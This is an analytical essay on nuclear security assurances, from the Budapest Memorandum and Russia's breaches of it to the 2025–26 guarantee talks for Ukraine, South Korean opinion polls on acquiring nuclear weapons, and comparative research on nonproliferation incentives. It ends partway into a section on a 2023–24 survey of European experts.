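Unlike the American assurance to Gaddafi, the assurances to Ukraine are in a published document that Russia signed, the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. Russia broke them in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. Ukraine has since sought a promise that would oblige other states to defend it.

### What Russia broke

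In February 2014 President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv after months of protests over his refusal to sign an agreement with the European Union. Within days Russian soldiers without insignia were occupying Crimea. The new authorities there held a hurried referendum on 16 March, and Russia annexed the peninsula two days later. It then armed separatists in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk and sent troops to support them. On 24 February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country, and that September it claimed to annex four more regions, parts of which it did not control.

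| Commitment in the memorandum | Russia's conduct |
|---|---|
| Respect Ukraine's independence and borders | Broke it in 2014 and 2022 |
| Refrain from the threat or use of force | Broke it in 2014 and 2022 |
| Refrain from economic coercion | Held up Ukrainian goods at the border in August 2013 to discourage the EU agreement, probably a breach |
| Seek Security Council action over aggression involving nuclear weapons | Has not used nuclear weapons, but vetoed resolutions on Crimea and on the 2022 invasion |
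| Refrain from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine | Kept it so far |
| Consult if questions arise | Stayed away from a meeting in Paris in March 2014 |

Russia's nuclear commitment to Ukraine covers only the use of nuclear weapons, not threats to use them. President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert in February 2022 to warn Western governments not to intervene. If he was also threatening Ukraine, he broke Russia's general promise not to threaten or use force.

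Russian officials have given several reasons for denying that Russia broke the memorandum. In March 2014 Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. But a change of government does not cancel a country's agreements, and Russia kept demanding repayment of the $3 billion it had lent Yanukovych in December 2013. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, later claimed that the memorandum obliged Russia only to refrain from using nuclear weapons, but that is only one of its six commitments. His ministry also argued that Russia had never promised to keep part of Ukraine in the country against its residents' will. But the memorandum did not allow Russia to send soldiers to bring about the Crimean vote, even if the vote had been free.

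In 2022 Putin invoked the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, claiming to protect two separatist republics that he had recognised three days earlier. The memorandum has an exception for self-defence, so he was appealing to one of its terms. But Ukraine had not attacked Russia, and the two republics were on Ukrainian territory. The UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, and the International Court of Justice ordered it to suspend its military operations.

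A stronger legal document would probably not have stopped Putin. In 1997 Russia and Ukraine signed a friendship treaty in which they recognised each other's borders. Both parliaments ratified it and nobody disputed that it was legally binding, but Russia broke it too.

### What the United States and Britain owed

The memorandum required the United States and Britain to respect Ukraine's borders themselves, which they did. It also required them to consult, and in March 2014 their foreign ministers met Ukraine's in Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but declined to attend. The United States and Britain also went to the Security Council, which the memorandum did not require in this case, and Russia used its veto there.

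Neither the United States nor Britain had promised in the Budapest Memorandum to send weapons or troops. President Obama imposed sanctions on Russia but refused to supply Ukraine with lethal arms, and the first American anti-tank missiles arrived in 2018. Between the 2022 invasion and January 2025, the United States gave Ukraine about $66 billion in military aid. President Trump suspended aid and intelligence sharing for about a week in March 2025 to push Ukraine towards a settlement. This did not breach the memorandum, because the aid was voluntary.

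America and Britain therefore did not break the Budapest Memorandum, though many Ukrainians, whose version of the text refers to guarantees, feel that they did.

Giovannini (2022), in *Negative Security Assurances After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, argues that the failure extends to the whole system of promises that nuclear states make to non-nuclear states. These promises rest on the UN Charter, unilateral pledges with varying exceptions, no-first-use policies, and treaties creating regional nuclear-free zones. She proposes that permanent members of the Security Council should lose their veto if they break their pledges, and that trade agreements should include a clause on nuclear threats. The clause would at least give weaker states trade benefits they could withhold. But Russia could block a resolution that put its veto at risk, and Giovannini concedes that her proposals would probably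 not have stopped Putin.

### The same text in Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same assurances as Ukraine on the same day, which allows a rough comparison.

In 2013, the year before Russia seized Crimea, Belarus complained that American sanctions were economic coercion of the kind the memorandum ruled out. The United States had imposed them on President Lukashenko's government over rigged elections and the jailing of opponents. The American embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding, but that the United States took its commitments seriously. It said the sanctions were meant to protect human rights and prevent proliferation, not to gain an advantage for the United States. The text supports this reading, because it bars only coercion meant to serve the interests of the state applying it. But the United States was interpreting its own promise,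 and Belarus had no court or arbitrator to turn to.

After a disputed election in Belarus in 2020, Lukashenko depended on Russian support to stay in power. Russian troops entered Ukraine from Belarus in February 2022, and three days later a referendum removed Belarus's commitment to be a nuclear-free zone from its constitution. In June 2023 Putin announced that the first Russian tactical nuclear warheads had arrived in Belarus. Independent analysts have identified a probable storage site in satellite images but cannot confirm that it contains warheads. Russia keeps control of the weapons and compares the arrangement to America's stationing of nuclear bombs in allied countries. In December 2024 Russia and Belarus signed a treaty under which Russia would defend Belarus, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

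Kazakhstan still has the borders it had in 1994. In 2014 Putin worried many Kazakhs by saying that they had never had a state before Nazarbayev created one. In January 2022 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked Russia and Kazakhstan's other allies to help him suppress violent unrest, and about 2,500 soldiers came and left within two weeks. That June, sitting beside Putin in St Petersburg, Tokayev refused to recognise the separatist republics in Ukraine.

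| | Ukraine | Belarus | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations with Russia | Sought closer ties with the EU and NATO | Increasingly dependent on Russia | Allied with Russia, but trades widely with China and the West |
| Outcome | Invaded in 2014 and 2022 | Territory intact, but with Russian troops and reportedly warheads | Territory intact |
| Main protection now | Its own army and foreign arms | A Russian guarantee | Alliance with Russia and balanced diplomacy |

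The wording of the assurances was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Russia's aims and each country's alignment explain much more. Kazakhstan's safety is weak evidence that the assurances worked, because Russia had less reason to attack an ally that was not trying to join a Western bloc.

Kazakhstan also belongs to the Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone. Russia, China, Britain and France have ratified a protocol that forbids them to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members, but the United States has not. Giovannini considers such protocols better than unilateral pledges because they are legally binding, but notes that Britain attached conditions when it ratified this one. The protocol would not protect Kazakhstan from a conventional invasion like the one Russia launched against Ukraine.

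### The offer of December 2025

In the spring of 2022 Ukrainian and Russian negotiators discussed a treaty under which Ukraine would become neutral and several states, including Russia, would guarantee its security. Russia wanted military help to require every guarantor's agreement, which would have let it veto help for Ukraine against a Russian attack. The talks failed. In 2024 Britain and the United States signed ten-year security agreements with Ukraine that promised weapons, training and consultations within 24 hours of a new attack. The agreements were more specific than the Budapest Memorandum, but neither obliged anyone to fight.

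In Berlin on 15 December 2025, American envoys offered Ukraine NATO-style guarantees as part of a settlement that would also require painful decisions about territory, according to Reuters' *US dangles security guarantees for Ukraine* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the offer would not stay open "forever" and that the administration planned to put the agreement to the Senate. The officials did not specify whether they meant a treaty, which would need a two-thirds vote. The Bush and Clinton administrations had refused Ukraine such a treaty in the 1990s.

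European leaders in Berlin published their own list of commitments, which DW quotes. If Russia attacked again, they would take measures to restore peace, which "may include armed force", intelligence and logistical help, or economic and diplomatic action. Each government could choose among these measures, so it could meet its commitment without sending troops. DW also cites a report that President Volodymyr Zelensky had agreed to drop Ukraine's bid to join NATO in return for guarantees.

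NATO's Article 5 is less definite than its reputation suggests, because it lets each ally take whatever action "it deems necessary" when another is attacked. Allies trust it mainly because NATO has a joint command, common war plans and troops stationed on its eastern border. South Korea's treaty with the United States is also vague, but the American troops there and the Combined Forces Command make up for much of that. If the United States gave Ukraine the text of Article 5 without similar preparations, Ukraine would have much less protection than a NATO member does.

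### Paris, and the missing American commitment

On 6 January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European states that support Ukraine, met in Paris. Reuters (2026) reported that the United States had for the first time backed the group's promise of guarantees, which leaders said would include binding commitments to help Ukraine if Russia attacked again. The opening of the coalition's *Paris Declaration* (2026) lists the United States among the meeting's participants. Ukrinform's *Security guarantees for Ukraine* took this to mean that American leaders had signed the declaration.

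According to European Pravda's *US commitment to aid Kyiv against renewed Russian aggression removed* (2026), the French president's office confirmed that the United States was not formally a party to the declaration. An earlier draft had mentioned an American commitment to support the coalition's troops if Russia attacked again, but negotiators removed it. European soldiers in Ukraine would need that support to be a convincing deterrent. The declaration's guarantees would also begin only once a ceasefire took effect. This keeps the guarantors out of the present war, but it gives Russia a reason to avoid a ceasefire.

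Six months later, in a chair's statement of 13 July published by the German government (2026), the coalition's members repeated that a lasting peace would need politically and legally binding guarantees. They also welcomed Trump's "strong statement of support" at the NATO summit in Ankara.

### "We got to get a deal first"

The peace talks stalled, and nobody worked out the December offer in detail. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and one of his envoys, revived it in Berlin on 19 November 2026. According to *Kushner says he believes Russia is ‘comfortable’ with NATO-like security guarantees* (Arhirova, Hatton and Dazio, 2026), he said Trump was "open" to a guarantee based on Article 5 if it was in America's interest and part of a broader security package. Kushner thought the Russians had become comfortable with the idea.

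Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected the U.S. idea the next day, calling any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine totally unacceptable, according to Reuters' *Russia Pushes Back Against U.S. Idea of NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026). Kommersant reported that Putin had said after meeting Trump in Shenzhen that he would discuss guarantees for Ukraine, but only together with guarantees for Russia.

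Trump then postponed the guarantee without withdrawing it. He told a press conference on 20 November that he did not want to discuss guarantees because "we got to get a deal first", according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump cites good talks with Putin on Ukraine* (2026). He attributed the contradiction between Kushner and Ryabkov to a "public relations war". Hours earlier, Russia had launched one of its largest air attacks of the war, killing eight people. In the longer version of his answer in ABC Color's *Trump* (2026), he added that the United States would help protect Ukraine once there was a deal.

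There is a case for this order, because no government can easily promise to defend a border that is still under negotiation. But Russia is demanding the rest of the Donbas, the eastern industrial area formed by Donetsk and Luhansk, where Ukraine has some of its strongest fortifications. If Ukraine gave up this territory first, it would be less able to defend itself and would have less to offer in exchange for the guarantee. Czechoslovakia had the same problem when it lost its border defences in 1938. *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026), a commentary in Khaleej Times, proposes that the parties sign the territorial terms and the guarantee on the same day, and that the guarantee then go to the Senate. This would be safer for Ukraine, as long as it did not have to give up any land before the Senate voted.

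Zelensky's questions are more basic. He was not sure that Ukraine and its partners understood Article 5 the same way, according to the Slovenian report *Zelenski od ZDA zahteva jasne odgovore*, and he wanted to know how they would respond when Russia attacked again. He also asked about American troops and bases, but American negotiators have ruled out both, as The Kyiv Independent's *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says* reports. After meeting General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, in Kyiv on 30 November, he said that the American and European sides had jointly confirmed specific options. He had still seen no written commitments to Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity.

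Six NATO diplomats fear that a weak response to a new attack on Ukraine would damage confidence in NATO's own Article 5, according to UA.News' *NATO allies fear Article 5 impact from US guarantees for Ukraine*, which relays a Politico article. Rose Gottemoeller, who worked in Clinton's White House and later became NATO's deputy secretary general, thinks the US offer will lack substance until Washington spells it out. Alona Hetmanchuk, Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, wants a legally binding agreement with an integrated command, joint plans, regular exercises, and foreign troops and equipment in Ukraine, which would cover most of what makes Article 5 credible.

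Some allies think NATO membership would be clearer than an imitation of it. French President Emmanuel Macron said in Berlin that the question of membership should be reopened, according to tportal's *Veliki pomak u pregovorima o Ukrajini*. Russia is even less likely to agree to membership.

In early December Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, dismissed Russia's call for a new European security system. tv3.lt's *Žiniasklaida* reports that he listed the Budapest Memorandum, the Helsinki Final Act and two later declarations on European security as documents that Russia had signed and broken. Ukraine no longer expects a Russian promise to protect it, so its safety depends on what the United States and Europe commit to do, and the United States has not yet put a guarantee in writing.

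### South Korean opinion before and after the invasion

Giovannini thought non-nuclear states might react to the invasion by joining nuclear alliances or building their own weapons, but she considered it more likely that they would become resentful and obstruct nuclear diplomacy. Opinion polls can test part of this. The best series come from South Korea, which has a nuclear-armed neighbour and the industry to build a bomb.

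Most South Koreans already wanted nuclear weapons before Russia's 2022 invasion. In December 2021 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research institute, surveyed 1,500 South Koreans and found 71 percent in favour of a South Korean bomb. The East Asia Institute, a research institute in Seoul, has since asked whether they support one "if the North Korean nuclear threat persists". Korea JoongAng Daily (2026) reports the following results:

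| Year | Support | Events that the newspaper links to the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6% | A series of North Korean missile launches |
| 2023 | 58.5% | The Washington Declaration |
| 2024 | 71.4% | Closer ties between North Korea and Russia |
| 2025 | 67.5% | |
| 2026 | 69.1% | Continuing North Korean threats |

The two surveys are worded differently, so they can be compared only roughly, but they show no sign that support jumped after Russia invaded. The institute also asks people to assume a continuing North Korean threat, which probably raises its figure.

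### The dip of 2023

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that South Korea might build its own bomb if the North Korean threat grew. On 26 April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. It created a Nuclear Consultative Group where the two governments would discuss planning for a nuclear crisis, and announced a visit by an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles, which docked in Busan that July. In return, Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT. The United States kept sole authority over its weapons and took on no new treaty obligation.

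Support for a South Korean bomb then fell by 11 points in the East Asia Institute's poll. The 2026 poll had 1,547 respondents. If the earlier samples were about as large, sampling error alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 3.5 points between two years. The fall in 2023 and the rebound in 2024 were therefore probably real, while the changes since 2025 may be sampling error.

It is much harder to show that the declaration caused the fall. The institute polled once a year, and it had no comparable group of South Koreans who had not heard of the declaration. The declaration may have made people feel better protected. They may also have followed Yoon, who had stopped talking about a bomb and renewed his country's promise not to build one. Other news that year could also have changed opinions.

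If the declaration reassured people, the effect was brief. Support for a bomb was back above 70 percent within a year, although the consultative group was still meeting. Fear of North Korea and Russia may have outweighed the reassurance, or the public may have stopped noticing it. The dip suggests that a patron's gestures can affect public opinion, but it is poor evidence that one declaration can keep support for a bomb low for long.

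Experiments can separate these causes better because researchers randomly assign the information that participants receive. In an experiment on South Korea published in 2020, the political scientist Lauren Sukin varied how credible the American nuclear commitment appeared. Support for a South Korean bomb increased when the commitment appeared more credible. She attributes this to fear that the United States might use nuclear weapons in a crisis when South Koreans did not want it to. An experiment cannot reproduce years of living under an alliance, but her result suggests that stronger promises may not always reduce demand for nuclear weapons.

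### What people mean when they say yes

Gallup Korea surveyed 1,001 adults in August 2026 and found 65 percent in favour of independent nuclear weapons and 30 percent against. The details in The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* suggest that fear of war explains only part of the demand. Of the 55 percent who did not think North Korea posed a real risk of starting a war, 58 percent still wanted nuclear weapons, which implies support of about 74 percent among everyone else. Support was higher among opposition conservatives (78 percent) than among supporters of the governing Democratic Party (60 percent). A better American guarantee would have limited effect on people who want nuclear weapons for status or independence.

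Support is also less firm than these figures suggest. In 2023 the Korea Institute for National Unification, a government research body, found about 60 percent in favour of nuclear weapons. Support dropped below 40 percent when interviewers mentioned possible consequences such as economic sanctions or the end of the American alliance. Most polls do not mention these consequences, though a South Korean government that wanted a bomb would have to face them.

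People closer to policy are much more reluctant than the public to seek nuclear weapons. In a survey published in June 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, questioned officials, members of parliament, scholars and business leaders in South Korea and Japan. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports that 75 percent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 percent of the Japanese were unsure or opposed their country having its own nuclear weapons. Because these figures include the undecided, they do not show how firm the opposition is. Still, only about a quarter of the South Korean respondents were in favour, compared with about two-thirds of the public in the other polls.

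The same survey indicates that if either country acquired nuclear weapons, support for doing the same could rise sharply in the other. CSIS experts thought this might matter more than a cut in American troops. The respondents were judging a hypothetical event, and their views might change if it happened.

The Khaleej Times commentary presents South Korean opinion as a reaction to Ukraine. It cites a Seoul National University survey from September 2026 that found 61.1 percent support for nuclear weapons, up from 51.8 percent a year earlier. But the East Asia Institute's figure rose by only 1.6 points between its 2025 and 2026 polls, so even the recent trend is uncertain. None of these polls separates the effect of the broken memorandum from that of North Korea's weapons or doubts about Trump.

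Ukraine's experience should also matter less to an ally with a real guarantee. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts about 28,500 American troops, and Ukraine had neither. South Koreans may still reasonably conclude from the war that American presidents were careful to avoid fighting a nuclear-armed Russia. North Korea can now threaten American cities, so a president deciding whether to defend Seoul would face a similar danger.

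### What governments have done

No government has openly started a nuclear weapons programme in response to the invasion. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, which placed both under the American nuclear umbrella. Poland's president asked the United States to station nuclear weapons on Polish soil, and Macron offered in 2025 to discuss how French weapons could help protect other European countries. These non-nuclear states concluded that they needed a stronger ally, and most of them could get one sooner and for less money than they could build a bomb.

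South Korea's government remains in the NPT and rejects nuclear weapons, despite public support for them in polls. But in November 2025 it obtained American approval to build nuclear-powered submarines and American support for a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. This reverses the American policy of the 1970s. An enrichment or reprocessing plant would allow South Korea to make a bomb much sooner if it ever lost confidence in the alliance.

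Ukraine has stronger grounds for wanting a bomb than any of these countries. Days before the 2022 invasion, Zelensky asked for consultations under the memorandum and warned that if they failed, Ukraine could regard the whole 1994 settlement as in doubt. In October 2024 he said he had told Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO. He explained the same day that Ukraine was not building a bomb and that he had been arguing for NATO membership. Ukraine has not used the right to reconsider that its parliament reserved in 1994. While it depends on foreign weapons and money, it could lose the support of the governments it is asking for a guarantee if it left the treaty.

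## What comparisons across many countries found, 2002 to 2026

Political scientists have compared dozens of countries over many decades to find out how often guarantees, rewards or threats stop a nuclear programme, which individual histories cannot show. In 2002 Ariel Levite drew attention to how many governments had begun seeking nuclear weapons and then stopped. Two years later Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published a dataset giving the years in which each country began to explore nuclear weapons, began to pursue them in earnest, and acquired them. Many later studies use these dates.

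Early statistical studies focused on the characteristics of the countries that might seek nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) wrote that states with enough industry, a serious rival and foreign nuclear help were more likely to get the bomb. They complained that there was "little systematic evidence" about whether other governments' policies made a difference, even though a patron can change its own policy far more easily than another country's industry or enemies.

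### Why a list of successes proves little

South Korea, Taiwan and Libya interest historians because their programmes ended. A list of such cases cannot show how often offers succeed, because it leaves out states that received similar offers and carried on. Adding Pakistan, North Korea and Iran helps, but the list still omits every state that considered a bomb and never started a programme. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count in which 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The other 15 caused no crisis for historians to study, and it is hard to tell whether they abstained because of protection, fear of punishment or lack of interest.

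Successful threats are especially easy to miss, because the patron never has to carry them out. Suppose that 20 states consider building a bomb. Fifteen trade heavily with the patron, expect sanctions and drop the idea. The other five have little to lose from sanctions and go ahead. The patron imposes sanctions on all five, and one gives in. A list of sanctions would show a success rate of 20 percent, although the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 states.

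Patrons also choose whom to protect. The United States gave most of its guarantees to states with a dangerous enemy, and such states have more reason than most to want a bomb. A simple comparison with safer countries could therefore make guarantees look useless even if they had prevented several programmes. It could also make guarantees look more effective than they are, since a government that accepts foreign protection may already trust the patron. Knopf reported in 2009 that specialists at a workshop had concluded that states with major security worries were the most likely to seek assurances and the hardest to convince.

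A security guarantee sometimes follows a nuclear weapons programme. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that a state's pursuit of nuclear weapons can strengthen a great power's commitment to it. South Korea may be an example, since the United States put its nuclear umbrella over the country in writing in 1978, after the South Korean weapons project had alarmed Washington.

Researchers try to reduce these biases by comparing states with similar wealth, technology and rivals. They cannot adjust for things nobody has measured, such as how much a leader privately trusts the patron.

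### Do guarantees prevent programmes?

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether a defence pact with a nuclear power makes a state less likely to seek its own bomb. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, improved the data on guarantees and explained why the earlier results conflicted. They found that guarantees significantly reduced proliferation. According to Gartzke and Kroenig, the result held for exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons.

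Bleek and Lorber also studied South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. That case shows a weakness in treating a guarantee as something a state either has or lacks. South Korea had its American defence treaty throughout, but Park's confidence in it changed. A dataset that records only the treaty would omit the troop withdrawals that frightened him.

In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Dan Reiter examined the parts of American-style protection separately. He found strong evidence that a patron's nuclear weapons on an ally's soil reduced the ally's motive to build its own, only very limited evidence that alliances did, and no evidence that foreign troops did. In his theory, foreign nuclear weapons ease an ally's fear of abandonment but worsen its fear of being dragged into a war, so some threatened states refuse to host them.

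A government that lets another country keep nuclear weapons on its territory probably trusts that country more than one that refuses, which could bias comparisons between hosts and other states. Patrons' motives seem a less serious source of bias, because Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found that nuclear powers usually deployed weapons abroad to protect allies and extend the reach of their own forces, with little thought of preventing proliferation. Hosting the weapons did not guarantee restraint, since South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany all hosted American nuclear weapons and still explored building their own.

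Fuhrmann and Sechser reached almost the opposite ranking when they asked what deters an enemy from attacking. In an article for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014), they concluded that public alliance commitments worked better than nuclear weapons deployed abroad. Both results can be true, because an enemy may believe a written commitment that the protected ally still doubts, and a patron that wants to prevent proliferation has to convince the ally.

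Just over thirty states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so classifying one or two countries differently can change the results of these studies. Many datasets leave out West Germany's interest in a bomb. Including it would add a state that wanted nuclear weapons despite heavy protection.

In 2016, Mark Bell put the usual explanations to a harder test by asking whether they helped predict which states would proliferate. An explanation can fit past cases well and still fail on cases the researcher set aside when building the model. Bell found that most of the proposed causes added little predictive power. Bleek and Lorber may therefore be right about the average effect of a guarantee, but a patron could not tell from that average whether a particular ally will be satisfied with its protection.

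### Alliance coercion and West Germany

The 12 protected states that looked into nuclear weapons are hard to explain if protection removes the motive for getting them. Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a state in danger can never be sure its patron will still defend it in twenty years, however many troops the patron has sent, so it wants both the guarantee and a bomb of its own. To prevent this, the patron has to threaten to abandon the ally if it continues and promise to keep protecting it if it stops. The threat works if the ally depends on the patron for its defence and cannot replace that protection.

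His detailed example is West Germany. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left open making them elsewhere with partners. In 1957 and 1958 it discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle took power in Paris and ended the talks. West Germany was by then one of the best-protected countries in the world. It belonged to NATO, hosted hundreds of thousands of American soldiers, and had troops of its own with physical access to American nuclear weapons under a NATO arrangement. But the United States had repeatedly considered leaving Europe during the 1950s, and the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, doubted that the American soldiers would stay.

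In January 1963 Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle, who wanted a Europe less dependent on Washington. President Kennedy's government feared a Franco-German bloc with its own nuclear force and threatened to withdraw American protection. When the West German parliament approved the treaty that May, it added a preamble reaffirming the country's ties to NATO. In August West Germany signed the treaty banning nuclear tests above ground.

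The Americans also offered the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, as a substitute for a German bomb. President Lyndon Johnson let the plan lapse, and Miller notes that West German interest in nuclear weapons then revived. NATO set up a group in 1966 that let West Germany take part in nuclear planning. Under further American pressure, West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969.

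The case supports Gerzhoy's claim that protection alone was insufficient, but it is weaker evidence of what made West Germany sign. Willy Brandt had become chancellor a month before the signing, and he wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, which a German bomb would have ruined. The election may explain some of what Gerzhoy attributes to the threat of abandonment.

Miller also objects that Gerzhoy does not specify how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. The lapse of the Multilateral Force suggests that troops and consultation were not always enough for West Germany. Miller then asks why an ally would start a programme if it could foresee the punishment, and answers that the United States did not have a reputation for punishing proliferation until the 1970s, so the West Germans may not have expected such harsh treatment.

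In a 2018 book, Alexander Lanoszka compared West Germany, Japan and South Korea at length and several other allies more briefly. He thinks American threats mattered less than Gerzhoy and others suppose. He found it easier to prevent an ally from starting a programme than to stop one already under way. Once an ally had started, its economic or technological reliance on the United States did more to end the programme than its military dependence. South Korea's need for reactor loans and Taiwan's for reactor fuel fit this finding well.

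### Sanctions that deter before they begin

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, applies the problem of unrecorded threats to American sanctions. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions on proliferators likely, and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. He argues that sanctions since then have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. States that relied on American trade and protection had too much to lose. Only isolated regimes went ahead, so the United States imposed sanctions on the governments least likely to yield.

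Nicholas Miller of Brown University notes that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. He found that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. He tested this on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, on his own list of American sanctions, and on the South Korean and Taiwanese cases.

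Other changes could explain part of the decline. Most countries joined the NPT in these years, suppliers tightened their export controls, and the Cold War ended. The link with dependence is better evidence for Miller, because those changes would not obviously have affected America's partners more than other states. But the United States usually also protects the states that depend on it for their security, so they may have abstained because they felt safe.

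Taiwan is a difficult case for his argument. It was among the most dependent states in the world, yet it resumed weapons work in the 1980s, after Congress had passed the 1978 law. Fear of sanctions seems to have made Taiwan hide its programme, and the CIA's informant then mattered as much as the threat of sanctions.

### Who gains from a reward

Research on rewards has concentrated on politics inside the receiving state. Etel Solingen edited a volume on how sanctions and inducements benefit some groups in a country and hurt others. One of its chapters, *Positive incentives, positive results?* (2012), argues that regimes differ in their security interests and in their concern for status, so outsiders must judge an incentive by its effect on a particular government. A trade agreement helps exporters and may increase their influence, while generals or officials who run a protected state industry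 may prefer isolation.

Reardon, who compared South Korea, North Korea and Libya, similarly argues that inducements work when they strengthen officials who already favour an agreement. He found that inducements succeeded in all three countries, while sanctions succeeded only in South Korea, an American ally. Threats and sanctions against North Korea and Libya led to escalation. Libya fits the theory fairly well, since the prospect of investment helped officials who wanted to open the economy. American aid to Pakistan in the 1980s went mainly to strengthen the military government that was pursuing the bomb, which may be one reason the aid did so little to restrain the nuclear programme.

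Reardon's three cases all produced an agreement, so they cannot show how often inducements fail. He counts the Agreed Framework of 1994 as a success because North Korea froze its reactors. A researcher who judged it by whether North Korea had a bomb in 2006 would count it as a failure. Reardon suggested that other researchers test the theory on more countries.

Rupal Mehta's 2020 book *Delaying Doomsday* covers states that gave up nuclear programmes and states that persisted. She argues that rewards work best when the state pursuing weapons also fears military attack. If she is right, comparisons that treat rewards and threats as alternatives will miss how they work together.

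### Petrovics's count of facilities

The most detailed comparison of policies is Petrovics (2021), *The Right Tool for the Job*. She combined 14 datasets covering 1945 to 2012 and recorded which of ten policies each state with a weapons programme faced each year. She measured outcomes by changes to the state's enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year. Closing a plant or reducing its scale counted as a roll-back, and opening or enlarging one counted as an expansion.

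This method can detect changes that a list of final outcomes would miss, such as Iran's temporary freeze in 2003. The table shows how often each outcome followed a year with or without a given policy.

| Policy the state faced | Roll-back without it | Roll-back with it | Expansion without it | Expansion with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 5% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
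| Limited defence agreement, such as a promise not to attack | 6% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Foreign aid | 9% | 6% | 16% | 13% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 9% | 6% | 14% | 16% |
| Explicit threat of force | 8% | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Military dispute, including attacks | 6% | 9% | 10% | 16% |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation is the most effective way to roll back a programme, and that coercion often backfires. She thinks aid is less effective than cooperation because it gives a government money without making it feel safer.

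Her full model, which accounts for the other policies, the period and each state's past behaviour, supports this conclusion much less strongly. A nuclear cooperation agreement multiplied the odds of a roll-back by about 1.8 (plausible range roughly 1.1 to 2.8). That would raise a state's chance of a roll-back in a given year from 5 percent to about 9 percent. None of the other inducements had a statistically clear effect on roll-back, and sanctions had no clear effect in either direction. The striking figure for threats of force rests on only 26 observations, six of which led to an expansion.

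Military disputes had the largest clear effect on roll-back in that model, multiplying its odds by about 2.8, but they also multiplied the odds of an expansion by about 1.9. Some of those roll-backs happened because an attacker destroyed the plant, which reveals little about whether the owner wanted to stop. Still, the model shows only that force is risky, as Petrovics also says, and not that cooperation works better.

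Counting plants creates a larger problem, because closing an old American plutonium plant counts as a roll-back but is not a renunciation of nuclear weapons. The United States has 19 roll-backs in her data and France has 13. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus have none, because they had thousands of warheads but no enrichment or reprocessing plants. The appendix lists 103 years with a roll-back, and 58 of them are from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. The rates in the table include about 77 of the 103, so at least 32 must come from those five. The five also sign many nuclear cooperation agreements, which could produce a link between agreements and closures that has nothing to do with rewards.

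*Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, an earlier presentation by Petrovics, left out the five powers and used a different statistical model. In that version, cooperation agreements were associated with 6.4 times the odds of a roll-back, but also with 5.4 times the odds of an expansion. Agreements with a rival had the strongest link to roll-back. Sanctions by an ally were associated with expansion more often than with roll-back, and the sender's military and economic power made little difference. The sanctions results conflict with the theory that dependence makes a patron's pressure effective. However, they cover only states that already had programmes, and Miller also expects sanctions to fail against most of those. The large differences between the two versions are a reason to distrust any single number from either.

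The order of events also complicates Petrovics's claim that Iran expanded its nuclear programme after 2005 in response to threats and new sanctions. Iran resumed its work in August 2005, before the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Her model compares each policy with the following year's outcome, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because governments often apply sanctions when they expect a programme to grow.

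Scholars also disagree about whether civilian nuclear help is a safe reward. Fuhrmann found that cooperation agreements could make proliferation more likely, and Kroenig found the same for transfers of sensitive technology. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that states receiving the IAEA's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were at greater risk of acquiring weapons. Rebecca Gibbons, however, found in 2019 that cooperation agreements dissuaded states without nuclear weapons from starting programmes. The type of help may explain some of the disagreement, since selling a state a reactor and its fuel makes it dependent on the seller, while helping it to make or reprocess fuel reduces that dependence.

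### Threats and withdrawals since 2024

Recent American demands that allies spend more on defence have prompted research on how threats of abandonment affect those allies. In a survey conducted between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts from sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for their country having its own nuclear weapons on a scale from 1 to 5, first under existing conditions and then in several hypothetical situations.

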